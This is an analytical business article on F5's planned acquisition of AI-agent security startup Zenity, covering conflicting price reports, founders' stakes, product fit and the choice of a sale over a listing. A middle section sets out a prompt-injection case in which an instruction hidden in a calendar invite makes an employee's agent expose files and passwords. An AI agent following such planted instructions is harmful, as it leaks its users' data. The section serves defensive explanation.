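F5 had been acquiring AI security companies for more than a year. It announced the purchase of the Irish company CalypsoAI for $180 million in September 2025 and of the US company SurePath AI in June 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *F5 хочет купить израильский стартап за 800 млн долларов* (2026). It also launched an AI security platform that June, which Alspach (2026) describes in *F5 CEO On Massive AI Security Opportunity* as a way to discover, test and secure AI models.

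F5 also needed to regain investors' confidence. Its shares fell about 20% on 28 October after it forecast slower revenue growth and lower margins for fiscal 2027, according to *F5 stock suffers worst day in more than a decade* (Bishop, 2026). At the same time, F5 planned to double its team of specialist AI security sellers, who would need products to sell.

The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist first reported the talks on 30 November. *F5 in Talks to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity* (Faisal, 2026) summarised its report of a deal worth about $1 billion in cash and stock, which neither company had confirmed. By the next morning, TheMarker, another Israeli business newspaper, had estimated the price at $750 million to $850 million. F5 announced the agreement two days later at about $700 million, nearly four times what it had paid for CalypsoAI.

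### Why the reported prices differ

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Calcalist, 30 November | About $1 billion | Cash and stock, before any agreement |
| TheMarker, by 1 December | $750 million to $850 million | Cash and stock, before any agreement |
| F5, 3 December | About $700 million | The business without its cash and debts; equity to retain employees is extra |
| Globes, 3 December | $900 million | $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock |

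F5's figure of $700 million has the best support. It appears in InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026), an AI-written summary of F5's filings with the US securities regulator. F5 will pay from its own cash and a loan of up to $500 million. EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) adds that the price is subject to customary adjustments and that the equity for employees is in addition to the price.

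A cash-free, debt-free price is what a buyer would pay for a business with no cash and no debts. When the sale closes, the buyer usually adds the company's cash to that price and subtracts its debts. If Zenity had $50 million more in cash than in debts, its owners would receive about $750 million, the cash figure in Globes. Zenity took in about $115 million from its Series C in August, so it could easily have a $50 million surplus.

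The $150 million in stock may be the equity that F5 is offering to keep Zenity's employees. Adding it to the $750 million gives Globes' total of $900 million. This is an inference, because InsiderPost's summary of the filings gives neither Zenity's cash balance nor the value of the retention equity.

The reported details also don't fit together perfectly. If Zenity has only $50 million of net cash, it has either spent more than half of its August funding within months, which would be fast for a company of 260 people, or has sizeable debts. Buyers sometimes count prepaid subscriptions as debt, which could explain part of the difference. Globes also reports that investors will receive F5 shares, though a buyer would not normally give investors equity meant to retain staff. The Jerusalem Post also put the price at roughly $900 million, but it may have relied on the same sources as Globes.

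The estimated rise in Zenity's value since August depends on which figure is used. Globes compared $900 million with the August valuation of $500 million and concluded that the company's value had nearly doubled. Deutscher cited a calculation by CTech, Calcalist's English-language technology site, that F5 was paying a premium of $200 million. But the August valuation included Zenity's cash, while F5's $700 million excludes it. If the $500 million included the new investment, the business without its cash was worth at most $385 million in August, and F5 is paying over 80% more. If it did not, the rise is at least 40%.

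### What the founders stand to receive

Globes' English edition reports that Kliger and Bargury each hold 10% of Zenity's shares and will each receive about $100 million in cash, plus tens of millions of dollars in F5 shares. These amounts seem inconsistent with the $750 million price it reports, since 10% of that is $75 million.

In the paper's Hebrew edition, Gilad gives about $100 million each, in cash and shares combined. This is more plausible, because 10% of the full $900 million is $90 million. The same journalist wrote both articles, so the English version may contain a translation error.

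Even the Hebrew figure is uncertain. If the $150 million in stock is retention equity, Kliger would receive about $75 million before tax directly from his shareholding. F5 could divide the stock as it likes, so his share of it could be larger or smaller than 10%, and he would probably have to stay at F5 for some time to collect it.

The figure of 10% for each founder may be out of date. Globes reports that Vertex owns about 15%, Intel Capital 12% to 13%, Third Point and DTCP about 10% each, and UpWest 5% to 6%. With the founders' combined 20%, that leaves a little over a quarter of the company for Norwest, the other new investors, M12 and the staff. Investors in the August round bought between a fifth and a quarter of Zenity. Some already held shares, so the percentages could still be right. But if the 10% figure dates from before that round, each founder now owns closer to 8% and would receive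 about $60 million in cash.

### What each company lacks

F5's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, promises to protect users, models and agents "with one set of controls". Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, explained the reasoning in a blog post that Otto quotes. His main point is that "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action", and he gave the example of a calendar invite:

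1. An attacker hides an instruction in the invite. Nobody has to click on anything.
2. An employee's agent processes the invite as part of its normal work and follows the hidden instruction.
3. The agent exposes files and passwords from the systems it can reach. It has permission for every step.

A tool that only inspects traffic may find nothing wrong here, because the agent is allowed to make each request. Zenity's software has a record of the agent's purpose and what it can access, so it is more likely to detect that collecting passwords is not part of managing a calendar.

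Zenity may recognise the problem and still be unable to stop it, because its software works largely through integrations, the connections that an agent platform offers to outside products. As Anand put it, "Zenity alone can enforce to the extent of its integrations." It can block the theft on a platform that lets outside products approve or refuse each action, but could do little more than raise an alert on one that only shares activity logs. Agents also rarely stay on one platform.

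That qualifies Zenity's August claim that it can stop any harmful action in advance. Anand had a reason to stress the gap, because he was explaining why Zenity needed F5. But Zenity has had to extend its real-time blocking one platform at a time, which supports his point.

F5 has the opposite problem. Its products sit in the path of traffic to the applications and models that agents call, so they can block a request whether or not the agent's platform cooperates, but they lack information about what the agent is supposed to be doing. Anand said that together the two could block the hidden instruction in the invite while still letting the agent read the invite and do its job. F5's controls would use Zenity's profile of each agent to recognise normal behaviour, and F5's traffic data would help train Zenity's models of agent behaviour.

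Under this plan, F5 can block only the traffic that passes through its products. If a Microsoft agent reads a Microsoft calendar and then opens files stored with Microsoft, that traffic might never pass through the customer's F5 equipment. The combined company would then still depend on what Microsoft lets Zenity do.

F5 will also gain Zenity Labs, which has more than 30 threat researchers. *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team contributed the first techniques for attacking agents to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

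F5 is paying a high price for Zenity, about 18 to 26 times the annual revenue that F5's forecast implies for the company. F5 cut its forecast of adjusted earnings for the fiscal year from $18.00–$18.30 a share to $17.25–$17.55, and it does not expect its margins to grow again until fiscal 2029.

Kliger's explanation, in a statement that Globes published, is close to F5's. He said Zenity lets organisations "say yes to AI adoption", much as he had once offered security teams a way to allow low-code tools. He said deciding when to react is critical because companies do not want to lose the productivity that agents bring. With F5, he said, Zenity would protect what agents do "from the user's request, through the model, to the result." His statement explains why the products might work well together, which a partnership could also have achieved, but not why he wanted to sell the company.

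### A sale instead of a Nasdaq listing

In the May 2026 Globes profile, Kliger said he aimed to list Zenity on Nasdaq. By December, he had agreed to sell it to F5, which is already listed there, so Zenity will not have its own listing if the sale goes through.

Kliger did not mention his earlier aim of a stock market listing in his statement about the sale, so his reasons for giving it up can only be guessed. Zenity was probably still too small to list successfully. Even at the growth rate Kliger claimed, it would have needed time to reach the revenue that stock market investors usually want from a software company.

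Competition may also have influenced him. NEWSru.co.il counts dozens of Israeli startups in AI security and places Zenity among the three leaders, with Noma and Onyx. Large security companies were also growing through acquisitions. CrowdStrike agreed in November to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion, and the week before, Palo Alto Networks announced a $4.5 billion purchase of Applied Compute. Companies of that size can sell agent security as part of a larger package, which makes it harder for a startup that sells little else to compete. F5 offered Kliger a large sales force and a price well above the August valuation, most or all of it in cash.

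Kliger may have been serious in May about listing on Nasdaq. But founders who are open to a sale also have good reasons to talk about a listing, because they can show employees that their shares could become valuable and show buyers that the company has an alternative.

### Kliger's position

Kliger is still Zenity's chief executive. F5's purchase of the company needs regulatory approval, and F5 expects to complete it in the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year (January to March 2027).

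Financing is unlikely to stop the sale. Under the agreement, F5 has to go ahead even if it fails to get the loan, and News1's *F5 במגעים לרכישת זניטי הישראלית בכמיליארד דולר* (2026) put F5's cash at $1.62 billion, more than twice the price.

The accounts of the agreement by Globes, Otto, Deutscher and Faisal don't mention a role for Kliger at F5 or whether he has agreed to stay. Faisal reports that the two companies will fully integrate into a single AI security platform, so Kliger will no longer head an independent company if the sale closes. The retention equity shows that F5 wants Zenity's employees to stay, and buyers usually want the founders to stay too, at least for the first year or two.
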